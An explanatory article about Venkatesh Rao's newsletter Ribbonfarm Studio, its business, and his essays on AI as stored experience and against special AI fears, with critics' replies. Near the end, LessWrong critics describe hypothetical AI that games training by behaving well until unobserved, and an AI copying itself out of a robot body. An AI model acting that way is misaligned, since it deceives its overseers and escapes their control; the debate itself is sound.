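# Venkatesh Rao's newsletter Ribbonfarm Studio and its essays on AI, 2019 to 2023

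## How the newsletter began, what it sold and who read it

Ribbonfarm Studio was a weekly email newsletter by Venkatesh Rao, an essayist and management consultant based in the United States. It covered technology, management, recent history and the nature of time, and between 2021 and 2023 Rao also published several essays on artificial intelligence in it. He argues in them that AI poses only ordinary engineering risks, contrary to much of the literature on AI risk.

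That dispute uses several specialized terms. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which enables it to write, answer questions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The rationalists are the community around the web forum LessWrong, whose members developed many of the standard arguments about AI risk. The postrationalists are a loose online circle that grew out of that community and rejects part of its outlook.

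### From Breaking Smart to Ribbonfarm Studio

Rao took a doctorate in aerospace engineering, worked as an engineer and researcher, and gave up salaried employment in 2011 to consult on his own. By then he already had readers for his essay blog, Ribbonfarm, which he had started in July 2007. He wrote there about management, physics, consciousness and Harry Potter films. In *My hit rate is good but not great*, a 2023 magazine profile in Courier, he recalled not caring much whether he was competent to write about these subjects. The blog's best-known series, The Gervais Principle, uses the American version of the sitcom *The Office* to explain office politics. Other posts popularized "legibility", a term he borrowed from the scholar James C. Scott, and "premium mediocre", his own term for mass-market goods presented as luxuries.

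The newsletter grew out of a consulting job for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which hired Rao in 2014 to spend a year studying its co-founder Marc Andreessen's claim that software is "eating the world". Andreessen had argued in a 2011 newspaper article that software companies were taking over one established industry after another. The firm let Rao publish part of the work, and on 28 July 2015 he put twenty essays, about 30,000 words, on a new site named Breaking Smart, with an introduction by Andreessen. His launch post, *Breaking Smart* (2015), also invited readers to sign up for a weekly email.

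Some comments under that post raised disputes that came up again later. One reader dismissed the essays as propaganda and suspected that Andreessen was involved in them. Another complained that they barely addressed the Singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence grows beyond its makers' control. Rao replied that he had long thought the Singularity "a meaningless red herring", so he was already sceptical about runaway AI about six years before his 2021 essay on superintelligence.

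Rao had meant to publish a new collection every two years. The second never appeared in that form, partly because consulting left him no time for ambitious essays and partly because the events he wanted to write about kept changing. On 17 May 2019 he moved his email list of 6,652 addresses from Mailchimp, a mass-mailing service aimed increasingly at marketers, to Substack, a platform for writers to send newsletters and optionally charge for them. In *The Life Equation*, Rao wrote that he moved because of the cost and because he liked the product. Mailchimp was charging him $90 a month for this list and the blog's smaller one, while Substack charged nothing up front and took 10% of any paid subscriptions. He wrote that he might add a paid track one day, but not for at least six months.

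Rao first tried charging for a separate newsletter. In 2019, after a Twitter poll in which a subscription newsletter beat a video course by 38% to 32%, he launched a weekly for independent consultants at $5 a month or $50 a year. In *The Art of Gig*, he described it as the product of eight years in the trade. The newsletter earned more than he had expected. He ran it until about May 2021 and later turned it into a two-volume book.

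That success gave Rao the confidence to charge the same price for Breaking Smart. He switched on paid subscriptions on 19 March 2020, according to *A little gift* (2020). By then the free list had just over 7,000 people and he had written more than 140 issues. He had planned to wait until May, when his fellowship at the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles would end, but he started early because he thought the pandemic bore out the ideas behind the two large projects the subscriptions would fund, and he wanted those ideas in circulation.

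Rao renamed the newsletter in June 2021. In *Upcoming Changes*, on 9 June, he told subscribers that the subject matter had outgrown a title about software, that the title punned on a television show nobody remembered, and that running two separate brands was a pain. He wanted a literal name and was choosing between Ribbonfarm Studio, Ribbonfarm Projects and Ribbonfarm Serials. Later that month, he reported in *Welcome to Ribbonfarm Studio* that the change was complete.

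On the newsletter's current About page, Rao dates the name Ribbonfarm Studio from 2019 to 2024, but his posts from the time leave no real doubt that the renaming happened in 2021. The newsletter moved to Substack in 2019 and, by his account in his mid-2022 *Year One Review*, also began to turn gradually away from its software theme that year. He seems to have combined these changes with the renaming in retrospect.

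### The blog as laboratory, the newsletter as studio

Rao ran both his blog and the newsletter throughout the period in which he wrote the AI essays, and he had a fairly explicit theory of what belonged in each. He eventually gave up the blog for the newsletter. According to Ribbonfarm's *For New Readers*, the blog ran until November 2024 and reached 1,133 posts.

In his *2020 Ribbonfarm Extended Universe Annual Roundup*, Rao described the blog as something like an R&D lab, with the newsletters downstream of it for ideas that had matured. By mid-2022 he was calling the blog a lab and the newsletter a studio. He used the blog for topics he did not yet know how to think about and for experiments with style and voice, and the newsletter for work where he more or less knew what he was doing and needed to execute it or write at greater length. In his *2022 Ribbonfarm Extended Universe Roundup*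 at the end of that year, he added that the newsletter was "outside-in", a place to process his reactions to the world, while the blog was for scratching personal itches.

The AI essays only loosely fit this scheme, under which they should cover topics Rao thought he had a grip on. In the mid-2022 review, he still classed his issues on AI and robotics as random one-offs that had not yet settled into a series. In 2023 he published a piece on language after AI on the blog, then remarked in his *2023 Ribbonfarm Extended Universe Roundup* that it probably deserved deeper treatment on Substack.

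The balance of effort did shift. The table sets the blog's output beside the newsletter's, using Rao's own year-end counts.

| Year | Blog posts | Newsletter issues | Share behind the paywall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53 | 29 | 19 of 29 |
| 2021 | 29 | 45 | about three quarters |
| 2022 | 23 | 48 | no figure given |
| 2023 | 16 | 45 | about 70% |

The 2020 blog figure includes guest posts, so Rao's own blogging fell less steeply than the figures in that column. Still, by 2023 he was writing nearly every week for the newsletter and about once a month for the blog, where much of his writing was closer to a personal journal.

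### Serials, one-offs and three rules

Each issue of the newsletter was either a one-off essay or an instalment of a serial, which was a book or essay series with its own index page. The newsletter had three serials when it was renamed. The Great Weirding is a history of the years 2016 to 2020, from the death of the gorilla Harambe, which became a huge internet joke, to the start of the pandemic. The Clockless Clock is a book about how the experience of time is changing as industrial society gives way to something else. After Westphalia follows the idea of a "public" over some nine centuries, from the peace treaties of 1648 to well into the future. By June 2021 Rao had written five chapters of The Clockless Clock over nine issues, three Great Weirding essays over six, and two After Westphalia essays.

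He was not happy with the pace. Subscriptions were supposed to make the long projects easier, and they had helped less than he hoped, because it is hard to compose a complex book in a single pass, in order, in public. So along with the new name he dropped the podcast, a free monologue that he neither enjoyed nor thought he did well, and gave himself three editorial rules:

1. Chapters could appear out of order. If chapter 11 was clearer in his head than chapter 6, he would write chapter 11.
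2. Working material could go out undisguised: research notes, book reviews, things that might end up as an endnote or on the cutting-room floor.
3. He could write up "lighthouse" ideas, themes such as serendipity or the future of computation that guided all the projects without belonging to any of them.

Rao acknowledged that the newsletter would become easier for him to write and harder for others to read, and that paying subscribers would get fewer and rougher words. He had already been publishing working material without labeling it as such, and gave his 2021 essay on AI and superintelligence as an example. He had written it as a preparatory note for chapter 10 of The Clockless Clock, his book about time.

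The rules did not achieve what Rao wanted. A year later, he found the newsletter easier to write and had finished a new seven-part series on management ideas from the crypto world in seven weeks. But he had not posted a chapter of The Clockless Clock in over a year, and the other two old projects, The Great Weirding and After Westphalia, were moving slowly. None of the three recovered in this period. In his *State of the Studio 2023*, he reported two research notes for The Clockless Clock but no progress on its main text or on the other two projects.

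The looser regime did produce new series, though Rao often recognized them only after he had begun writing them. He explained in his *State of the Studio 2022* that he tended to write several one-off essays around a topic before noticing that it held a longer project, and then collected the earlier pieces as "prequels". His series on AI and crypto, Mediocre Computing, started this way in late 2022. Serial instalments made up 33 of the 48 issues in 2022 and 29 of 45 in 2023.

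### What subscribers paid for

When Rao turned on subscriptions, he originally planned to split the newsletter evenly between free and paid pieces. He sketched a four-week cycle of a free podcast or essay on something current, a paid instalment of The Great Weirding, another free piece, and a paid chapter of The Clockless Clock. Comment on current themes would mostly be free and the serials mostly paid.

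The newsletter shifted towards paid content almost at once. Rao's *Complete 2020 Roundup* lists ten free podcast episodes, eight one-off essays and eleven serial instalments, and all nineteen essays and instalments were behind the paywall. The podcast had become the free half of the plan, and Rao then dropped it. That probably partly explains why about three quarters of the 45 issues in 2021 were for subscribers only, even though he had promised when he renamed the newsletter that the mix would stay roughly the same.

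The best figures for the business date from mid-2022, when Rao published them as part of an effort to make it normal to discuss such numbers. He had 12,277 subscribers, of whom 732 paid, and Substack put his annualized revenue at just under $32,000. A year earlier he had 11,250 subscribers, of whom 662 paid, so the paying share had hardly changed, from 5.88% to 5.96%.

Revenue per paying reader was a little under $44 a year. If all 732 had paid the 2020 annual price of $50, revenue would have been $36,600, and anyone paying monthly would have raised it further. Rao does not say whether the revenue figure is before or after fees. If it is after fees, Substack's 10% cut explains most of the shortfall. Otherwise, a fair number of the 732 must have had discounts or free subscriptions.

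Growth in paid subscriptions was also slowing. They reached just over 500 in the first nine months, then grew by roughly 160 in the next six months or so and by only 70 in the twelve months after that. Rao joked that he had slipped from a C-lister on Substack to a D-lister as established journalists arrived with audiences they had built elsewhere.

Rao reported a sharp jump in subscribers in late 2022, which he credited to Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, Substack's own network effects and some experiments with his paywall. He did not list ChatGPT, which was a few weeks old at the time. He put no number on the jump, and neither of his year-end reviews for 2023 includes a subscriber count, so it is unclear whether about 6% of the new subscribers paid, as before.

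The newsletter was Rao's second-largest source of income in 2021, behind his biggest consulting client. At the end of 2022 he reminded newer readers that consulting still paid most of the bills. A year later he wrote that income from the newsletter let him turn down clients he did not want, and he gave this as one reason for staying on Substack despite misgivings about the platform.

Some of those misgivings were about how the newsletter form affected his writing. In his *2021 Ribbonfarm Extended Universe Annual Roundup*, Rao complained that newsletters "pull" reactions out of a writer. He said his own issues had begun to read like op-eds, responding to public debate in other people's terms, whereas blogging had always pushed him to invent concepts and coin words. He thought money was a large part of the reason: "Blog posts are a food crop, newsletters are a cash crop." He then partly took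 this back, saying he was playing devil's advocate and would not write a newsletter if he really believed it.

The complaint only partly fits the AI essays. Several respond to the news of the time, but the essays are also full of newly coined terms, which Rao said the newsletter form discouraged.

### Who was reading

No reader survey exists, so the audience has to be inferred from indirect evidence. Rao's remarks about readers' ages are about the blog. He thought its early readers had mostly been within a decade of his own age (he was 48 in 2022) and that the youngest new ones were 17 or 18. Many newsletter readers probably found him through Twitter, where his main account passed 50,000 followers in 2021, more than four times the size of the mailing list.

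The Yak Collective gives a closer view of the most committed readers. Rao and a few friends started this network of independent consultants in March 2020 through the Art of Gig newsletter. Rao's *2020 Roundup* for that newsletter put the network at more than 600 people by the end of the year. By 2022 it had shrunk to what he described as a small but dedicated group, which met weekly to study robotics, governance and distributed systems. Its members liked tinkering with technical things together in their spare time. Because the network recruited from a newsletter about consulting, it surely over-represents the self-employed.

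Outside sources support this account. *Breaking Smart*, an entry in the GovLab research group's collection on innovation in governance, presents the 2015 essays as technology analysis. The show notes for Rao's episode of the Longform podcast include Andreessen's article and Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. Courier said he had a "cult online following" of people who like the internet best when it feels handcrafted and a bit misshapen.

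Ribbonfarm also has a reputation as a gathering place for postrationalists, though the evidence for this is thinner. It did have ties to the rationalists. Jacob Falkovich, known in rationalist circles for his own blog, wrote 23 instalments of a series for Ribbonfarm in 2019, and Rao thanked him for them in his *Complete 2019 Roundup*. But Rao never uses the word "postrationalist" in his yearly reviews of the blog from 2019 to 2023, and there is no good reason to say he accepts the label. His remarks to Courier suggest he would rather not have one. He said he had sought out contributors very different from himself, including monarchists and anarchists, and he was content with the description of Ribbonfarm as "more like an airport than a community", a place people pass through and perhaps take a souvenir from.

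Rao renamed the newsletter Contraptions in October 2024 and stopped putting his posts behind a paywall in late 2025.

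## The 2021 essay that describes AI as stored experience

In *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence* (11 May 2021), Rao proposed thinking about AI in terms of time instead of intelligence. In his view, a modern AI system holds more digested experience than anyone could gather in a lifetime, and people can attach that experience to their own minds. He suggested the name "artificial time". The essay came out a few weeks before the newsletter changed its name, and Rao later added it to his Mediocre Computing series.

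### From more data to borrowed experience

Rao starts from a 2009 paper by three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira. Pereira (2009) announced it in a notice titled *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, where he urged his field to stop chasing extremely elegant theories and use the data it had. Anderson (2015), in *Creating a Data-Driven Organization*, quotes the paper's central claim that simple models with a lot of data "trump more elaborate models based on less data".

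Rao accepts this but says it holds only under certain conditions. Cheap storage supplied the data, and machine learning supplied the simple algorithms. These are fairly short programs that find patterns in the data, and they replace long programs in which programmers spell out the rules.

The next step depends on the difference between training a model and using it. During training, powerful computers process the data and produce a model, a compact summary of whatever in the data helps with decisions. Applying the finished model to a new case, called inference, often takes so little computing that a phone can do it. So although gathering the experience takes a lot of computing, almost anyone can use it afterward.

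Machines can pool their raw records of experience in a way that people cannot. Someone who reads Rao's essay gets his conclusions without the years of reading behind them, and everything a human tradition passes on has to go through one mind after another. In a self-driving fleet, each car can learn from the miles that all the others drove. A person who learns from such a machine therefore draws on experience that no human could have lived through, and Rao thinks "time" describes what that person gains better than "intelligence" does. If age is measured by stored experience, GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is older than the pyramids.

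The argument is weakest on the last transfer, from machine to person. Rao suggests that a human brain might hold a digested model because the model is small. But nobody can copy a model into a brain the way they can copy one onto a phone. The learner still takes in one game or one page at a time, as any student of a very good teacher does. How much a person can absorb this way is an empirical question, and Rao's main evidence comes from chess.

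### The chess player "raised by AIs"

In centaur chess, teams of a human and a computer play each other. Rao called Magnus Carlsen, who took the world title from Viswanathan Anand in 2013 at age 22, a "latent centaur". Carlsen had no computer help during his games, but Rao thought that growing up with chess programs had made him a different kind of player. He put Carlsen's real age at 200 and predicted that whoever unseated him would be 2,000 years old. Rao said that he was not a chess player and was relying on commentary he had read.

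Carlsen had contradicted this story twice before the title match. In a 2011 interview, which Chess in Translation published in English, he said that for his first few years he worked with a board and books and did not use a computer even as a database. At 11 or 12 he had not heard of ChessBase, a leading chess database program. He said his fundamental understanding of the game "was formed without machine involvement". In 2013, according to The Hindu's *Anand did not follow my advice!*, he told reporters, "I am not part of the computer generation."

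These are Carlsen's own recollections, and his interviewer in 2011 found them hard to believe. Observers did find his play somewhat mechanical. One respected commentator called it "bloodless and soulless" after the 2013 match, though ChessBase (2014) disagreed, and Fortune (2016) remarked on his willingness to play "ugly", supposedly computer-like moves. Carlsen also said he first needed a computer so that he could play chess online. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) treats his rise in Norway, a country with little chess history, as a sign of how far PCs and the internet had opened up access to games and opponents. But this access mostly gave players human experience faster.

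A worse problem with the example is that the chess engines of Carlsen's childhood did not learn from data in Rao's sense. Programmers wrote human chess knowledge into them, and their strength came from searching enormous numbers of moves, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Even if engines had raised Carlsen, they would have been complex algorithms with little data, the sort of system that loses in the first step of Rao's argument.

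Carlsen does fit the idea six years later. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and in June 2019 Carlsen said its influence had made him "a very different player". Nielsen (2019), who ran Carlsen's analytical team, traces the borrowed ideas through that year's games in *When Magnus met AlphaZero*. His examples include advancing the h-pawn toward the enemy king and castling on the side where the king looks exposed but has more squares to move to. Several of these games were draws, so they are better evidence that Carlsen's style changed than that he became stronger.

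Schut and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can learn concepts from a machine and then use them without it. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero that do not appear in human games and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. The players first tried a set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines, then tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. These gains are encouraging for Rao, but each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and one of the concepts the paper describes in detail was not learned at all.

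Larger studies give a mixed answer:

- In Go, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million professional decisions from 1950 to 2021. Decisions improved significantly after superhuman AI arrived, partly because players tried more new moves.
- In chess, Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. Only the youngest top players gained markedly in the late 1990s, and engines built on neural networks have had no significant effect so far.
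- Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, found that early chess computers helped players who lacked human partners. Those players did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes, though, because the machines did not make them.

Carlsen gave up the title rather than losing it to a 2,000-year-old successor, and Gukesh Dommaraju won it from Ding Liren in 2024 (Rediff, 2024). ChessBase's *The young king faces his toughest challenge* (2026) calls Gukesh the youngest undisputed champion in history, which seems to support Rao. But Gukesh is a poor example of a player trained by machines, because according to Open's *D Gukesh*, he agreed as a boy to stop analysing his games with engines, at the request of a coach who largely avoids them. He surely absorbed some engine ideas anyway, since they appear throughout modern opening theory.

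### 100.2 years per year

Rao calls a person's total experience, lived and borrowed, their data age. He guesses that a hundred years of ordinary life contain about 20 years of new experience, or 0.2 years per year lived, because people repeat themselves so much. He supposes that the right machine could add another 100 years of experience annually, so the person's data age would grow by 100.2 years per year.

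The 100 makes up almost all of that total, and Rao does not derive it from anything. He admits that he "made up" Carlsen's 200 years and the similar figures around it "for rhetorical effect", and that it is unclear what such an age would mean. He thinks someone could conceivably work out a systematic estimate, but he does not try.

The two terms in the sum do not seem to measure the same thing either. Rao removes repetition to get the 0.2 but not the 100, although a model that learns from human writing takes in all the repetition in it. His discounts also vary widely. He estimates that a century in a stable town of 10,000 people, nominally a million years of life, might hold 230 years of real experience. That is three or four days for each of the 20,000 to 30,000 people who might live there in that time. A few lines later he puts the average person's contribution to the human record at no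 more than a few minutes. Both could be true if towns repeat each other's experience as much as neighbours do, but Rao gives no way to check.

A workable measure might be the number of years of ordinary practice needed to match the improvement from a year with the machine. Nobody has analysed the chess data that way, but steady gains over four decades do not look like players gaining a hundred years of experience each year. Elite players are a hard test, though, since they have little room left to improve.

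Readers raised related objections in the comments on The Dosage Makes It So's *It's Not Superintelligence, It's Superhistory*, an admiring retelling of the essay. One asked whether students gain 35,000 years of microbiology the moment they hear about germ theory, and only slightly more from the next discovery. The same reader doubted that AI could tell good research papers from bad ones. Another pointed out that a chess master who knows chess theory well also passes on centuries of play. Rao had an answer to the chess objection, which was that human traditions lose information at every mind they pass through. The germ theory objection is harder to answer because it challenges the whole idea of adding up experience in years.

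### Whether the new name removes the worry

Rao ends by telling readers that machine time is extending their own powers, and that this describes events better than the rise of superintelligence does.

Calling AI stored experience changes what people expect of it, because experience is specific to a domain. For example, 200 years of chess would not teach anyone surgery. Someone who thinks of AI this way will expect it to be strong where experience is easy to record or simulate, and will want an argument before believing that one system could beat people at nearly everything.

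But Rao then makes predictions that bring back most of people's worries about AI. He expects AI systems to outgrow human data, to make decisions in areas where humans have no experience, and to lose their value if organizations slow them down to human speed. A system with a thousand years of practice in programming, finance and persuasion, working faster than its supervisors could follow, would be a superintelligence for most practical purposes. A very experienced system could also still work against its users, so describing AI as stored experience doesn't solve the alignment problem. Rao describes people as adding the AI's experience to their own, but two of his examples, self-driving cars and automatic landing systems, take over from the driver and the pilot.

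A month later he wrote, "There is no AI alignment problem," in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), a Twitter thread of 15 June about people who expect a technological singularity. He compared their belief in artificial general intelligence, a machine with an all-purpose intellect, to expecting that ever-better airplanes will turn into a time machine. But he credited them with inspiring talented people at OpenAI and DeepMind, much as alchemy once prompted discoveries in chemistry. He offered the superhistory essay as his own attempt at "chemistry, not alchemy".

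Much of the thread is about motive. Rao thinks clever people overrate cleverness. He likes two-by-two diagrams, and he compares these people's fear to him worrying that someone will discover a diagram that destroys the world. The comparison is funny, and his diagnosis is possibly true of some people, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. He also argues that intelligence brings diminishing returns, since people with record IQs often lead unremarkable lives. If so, experience presumably brings diminishing returns too, but the calculation that reached 100.2 doesn't allow for any.

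### Will AI outgrow human bias?

Rao calls the human biases that AI systems pick up from their data "almost an irrelevant footnote". He agrees that developers should reduce them in the short term, but he expects the systems eventually to take in so much non-human experience that it outweighs the inherited biases. In his hiring example, a model that learns from past interviews will copy the interviewers' prejudices. But if someone could turn hiring into a game that the model plays against itself, as DeepMind's system did with Go, he thinks it would soon pick surprising candidates who turn out brilliantly.

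Something like this did happen in chess. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero does not share human players' rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early. But chess has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Hiring has no exact rules or undisputed result. Someone must decide what counts as a good employee, that judgment takes years, and the employer never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. If the score comes from managers' appraisals, it will include their biases, and more training would only make the model better at satisfying them. Rao's prediction is plausible for tasks where results can be checked without human judgment, but he gives no reason to expect it where people decide what counts as success.

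### Reception, and Rao's own writing

The Strelka Institute, a design school in Moscow, invited Rao to lecture on the essay that summer. The lecture was part of a five-month programme on terraforming run by the theorist Benjamin Bratton, whose book on the subject Rao recommends in *The First Terraforming*. Rao (2021), in *Superhistory Redux*, told subscribers that he spent the first 40 minutes explaining his perspective. In July 2022 Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, called the essay "excellent" on Twitter and recommended it for its idea that AIs can be hundreds or thousands of years old.

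Other writers picked up Rao's invented numbers. Forte Labs, a company that teaches note-taking methods, adopted the term "artificial time" and described Carlsen as the first champion to have trained mainly against computers, "more like 200 years old" when he won. The Dosage Makes It So put his age at 250. Neither mentioned that Rao had admitted making the figure up.

In the essay, Rao also predicted that AI would change writing "pretty soon", and he thought that with the right assistant he could write like a 1,046-year-old instead of a 46-year-old. From early 2025 he published AI-assisted essays in a separate section named Sloptraptions, with labels and usually the prompts. Newsletterly's directory entry *Venkatesh Rao*, which reproduces an older description of the newsletter, gives the mix as roughly half handwritten and half AI-assisted. In a 2025 essay, Rao called the boundary between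 handwritten and AI-assisted writing "destined to disappear". In *Revenge of the Dilettantes*, he wrote that *Configurancy*, published on 11 December 2025, was the first post he thought he could not have written in any form without AI. ChatGPT even helped name its main concept, although coining names had been his signature move.

On 5 September 2026, Rao declared the newsletter "fully AI-native" and dropped the labels. He explains on the About page that readers should now assume AI had some part in everything, and that fully handwritten work is the exception. Readers seem to have stayed. On his archive page, six of the labelled essays from January to July 2026 have 16 to 67 likes each, while five issues from late October to mid-November have 46 to 935. The comparison is rough because readers had to opt into the section that carried the labelled essays.

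Rao was right that AI would change writing, at least his own, though not quite in the way he described. In 2021 he hoped to explore the inner workings of language models and write as no human ever had. He now says he is content to sound like an "index-fund voice", an average of everyone, and finds that AI tones down his quirks but encourages his taste for grand theories. He also complains, half joking, that millennials have contaminated the training data with too much sincerity, which would mean that at least one human bias remains. He has become an ordinary centaur, working with the machine beside him. He does not say whether he would now write better without it, as a latent centaur should.

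## The 2022 essay against special fears of AI, and its critics

When Rao described AI as stored experience in 2021, he left open whether a very experienced machine could turn on people. In August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out, he published *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, in which he argued that nobody had yet managed to ask that question properly. A reader linked to the essay on LessWrong on 21 August in a post also titled *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022). Rao had often stated his view and then walked away from the conversation, not always politely, so he wrote the essay to set down at least a skeleton of his argument. He puts special fears of AI in the same class as fear of ghosts or of going to hell.

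### The argument in six steps

Rearranged into premises and a conclusion, Rao's case runs as follows:

1. AI poses ordinary engineering risks, which ordinary risk management can address.
2. Special fears of AI, those that treat it as a different kind of danger from other technologies, rest on words such as "general intelligence", "sentience" and "intentionality". Nobody has defined these well enough to reason with them.
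3. Before anyone can sensibly credit a machine with a "super" version of such a trait, there has to be something it is like to be that machine.
4. That requires a worldlike experience, which a machine can get by being situated and embodied.
5. The text and images of the internet are not worldlike.
6. So there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3 or the image generator DALL-E 2, and special fears about what such systems will grow into are not well posed.

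Rao uses "ordinary" to describe the kind of risk, not its size, so someone could accept the first premise and still expect a catastrophe. His ordinary AI risks include killer drones, a software update that disables whole fleets of Teslas, and trading algorithms that lose billions. His comparisons from other technologies include nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world.

Rao uses "hyperanthropomorphism" to mean crediting AI with "super" versions of traits that people barely understand in themselves. He borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that a sentence can be easy to follow and still be nonsense. But he thinks the terms for these traits do refer to something real, and he compares them to the dragons on old sea charts. The sea is dangerous, and a spear bought for dragons may work on a shark, though any spell cast on the spear has no effect.

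Rao counts most talk of alignment among the spells. He accepts that someone who sets a thermostat to 68°F has "aligned" a very simple machine with their wishes. But he thinks people go from there to discussing the unknowable goals of a machine god without noticing that "intention" no longer means anything definite.

### The bus schedule and the robot salamander

Rao thinks people predict superintelligence by extrapolating from a measure on which programs keep improving. For example, a Go program looks more moves ahead than any human player, so they conclude that it is more intelligent and that further progress will lead to superintelligence. Rao replies that, by this standard, a printed bus schedule thinks 1,000 moves ahead and is "smarter" than anyone who can't memorize it.

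Rao is right that looking ahead is not the same as intelligence. But one LessWrong reader pointed out that if roadworks close a street next Monday, a bus schedule will be wrong and cannot correct itself. A Go program responds to whatever its opponent does. People who worry about AI mostly worry about this ability to keep reaching a result as circumstances change, which a bus schedule lacks.

The third premise comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat, as opposed to what it would be like for a person to be one. Rao shortens "something it is like to be" to SIILTBness and assumes that every animal at least as complex as a salamander has it. He doubts that a computer could have it, but grants that it could to give his opponents the best possible case.

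His thought experiment starts with a living salamander. Someone replaces its neurons one by one with silicon circuits that do the same job, until its whole brain is silicon and it has become robot A. Someone also builds robot B from scratch, with the same sort of silicon brain. The two behave much alike. Perhaps the procedure slowly killed the salamander, and neither robot has an inner life. Perhaps A has an inner life and B does not, even though their brains work the same way. Or perhaps B had one all along, and the salamander came to share it. Rao finds none of these answers satisfying but cannot rule any of them out, so he stays open to the idea that computers could have experiences.

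He chose a salamander because salamanders are not clever. He wants to show that SIILTBness has little or nothing to do with intelligence, and therefore that more computing power won't produce it. But this makes the third premise harder to defend. If experience and intelligence are that separate, a machine could presumably be very intelligent, in whatever sense matters for safety, without having any experience at all.

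### What counts as a worldlike experience

William James wrote that a baby starts out in a "blooming, buzzing confusion". Rao thinks the baby learns to tell itself apart from the world because the world really exists and has a structure that a child can discover. Things within reach are solid, distant mountains look nearly flat, and the view changes predictably as the child moves. The child ends up with a boundary between itself and the world, maps of both, and a sense that some of the things outside have minds too.

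Rao defines situatedness as having a particular place in space and time and a boundary between oneself and everything else. He defines embodiment as consisting of matter that one tries to protect, enlarge or keep going. Robots can have both, but Rao says a language model has neither. He says it learns from a junk heap of recordings and remarks that is not about the world in the way a baby's field of vision is. At best, it might have something like a dream, with an order in time but no space. He allows that such a system could be dangerous, but only in the way a deranged stranger with a brick is.

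Much of this is true by definition. Rao says an experience is worldlike exactly to the extent that there is something it is like to be the one having it, so no discovery about bodies or data could count against the link between the two. His test for situatedness is also odd. He says there is something it is like to be a robot if, at the very least, a person can inhabit its body through a headset wired to its sensors and motors. An ordinary camera drone would pass this test. Rao also confuses what it is like for a person to be the robot with what it is like for the robot itself, a mistake he had just warned against.

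Rao makes weaker claims about the importance of having a body than his critics sometimes suggest. He calls situatedness and embodiment only "partially sufficient" and says that being like a robot is only one way to have a worldlike experience. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and has no body.

### Does a dangerous machine need an inner life?

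Several LessWrong readers objected to the third premise. One stopped reading early because the essay seemed to be about consciousness, which has very little to do with the fears people discuss on that forum. Another asked why an AI could beat every human at chess, which does not require consciousness, but not at politics or war.

Another reader made the point using evolution, which has no mind or aims but still produces viruses that bring whole societies to a halt. Someone could likewise simulate what an enormous number of robot designs would do to the world, then build the one that best met some target. The result could be disastrous even if only the victims were conscious. On this view, intelligence is whatever lets a search succeed with fewer tries, a rough definition that uses none of the words Rao objects to.

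The longest response came from a LessWrong user called ukc10014, who had worked in financial markets for 18 years. He used the AI researcher Richard Ngo's definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that does at least as well as people across a wide range of mental tasks, such as running a company or writing software. The definition is unclear in borderline cases, but people can check whether a system meets it. He also described scenarios by Ngo and another researcher, Ajeya Cotra, in which training rewards a system for looking helpful. The system learns how its trainers judge it and behaves well until it no longer has to, which it could do without having experiences.

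Rao would probably say that describing a system as one that "behaves well until it no longer has to" begs the question by assuming that the system has intentions. But he accepts that a thermostat has simple intentions, because it keeps pushing the temperature towards a set point. An AI agent that keeps working towards some result on a computer has intentions in the same sense, though it has many more ways to reach that result. Rao gives no reason why this simple sense should stop applying as the machine gets more capable. This is the most serious objection, since the rest of his argument depends on the premise it challenges.

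### If AI needs a body, someone will build one

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, supposed for the sake of argument that Rao was right and only an AI trained in a robot body could become a powerful agent. Even then, he wrote, people would sooner or later train one that way, because they already know how to put AIs in robots. Once trained, the AI could copy itself into a simulated body, and after that it would need only computing power. Byrnes, who admitted that he had only skimmed the essay, thought it resembled a familiar bad argument, in which someone says that current methods won't produce human-level AI, concludes that the risk is silly, and then describes the method that will.

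He also drafted a question asking Rao whether he thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. Only paying subscribers could comment on the newsletter, so another LessWrong user copied the question to the comments.

It was a good question, because Rao says almost nothing at this point in the essay. He grants that an AI with worldlike training might eventually pose a coherent alignment problem, but he puts the chance of getting that far at about the chance that ghosts turn out to be real, and he gives no argument for those odds.

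Rao did give one in the comments. He called the route through robot bodies "rife with massively unlikely developments", though he agreed that forever is a long time. Mostly he argued that such an AI would be less powerful than people imagine. He wrote that the hard part of getting anything done is dealing with the world, and that computing power helps with that only up to a point. An agent with a hundred times as much computing power as a human would not be a hundred times as effective. He thought effectiveness levels off and that humans are already close to the limit, which may be partly why evolution has not produced anything smarter. He therefore thought "aligning" an embodied AI would at most resemble dealing with sharks or the Covid virus.

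Diminishing returns to intelligence are plausible, because experiments take time, other people get in the way, and thinking can't speed up some physical processes, such as concrete setting. The claim that the limit lies near the human level is much weaker. Evolution is poor evidence for it, because large brains need a lot of food and make birth dangerous, and neither problem affects a data centre.

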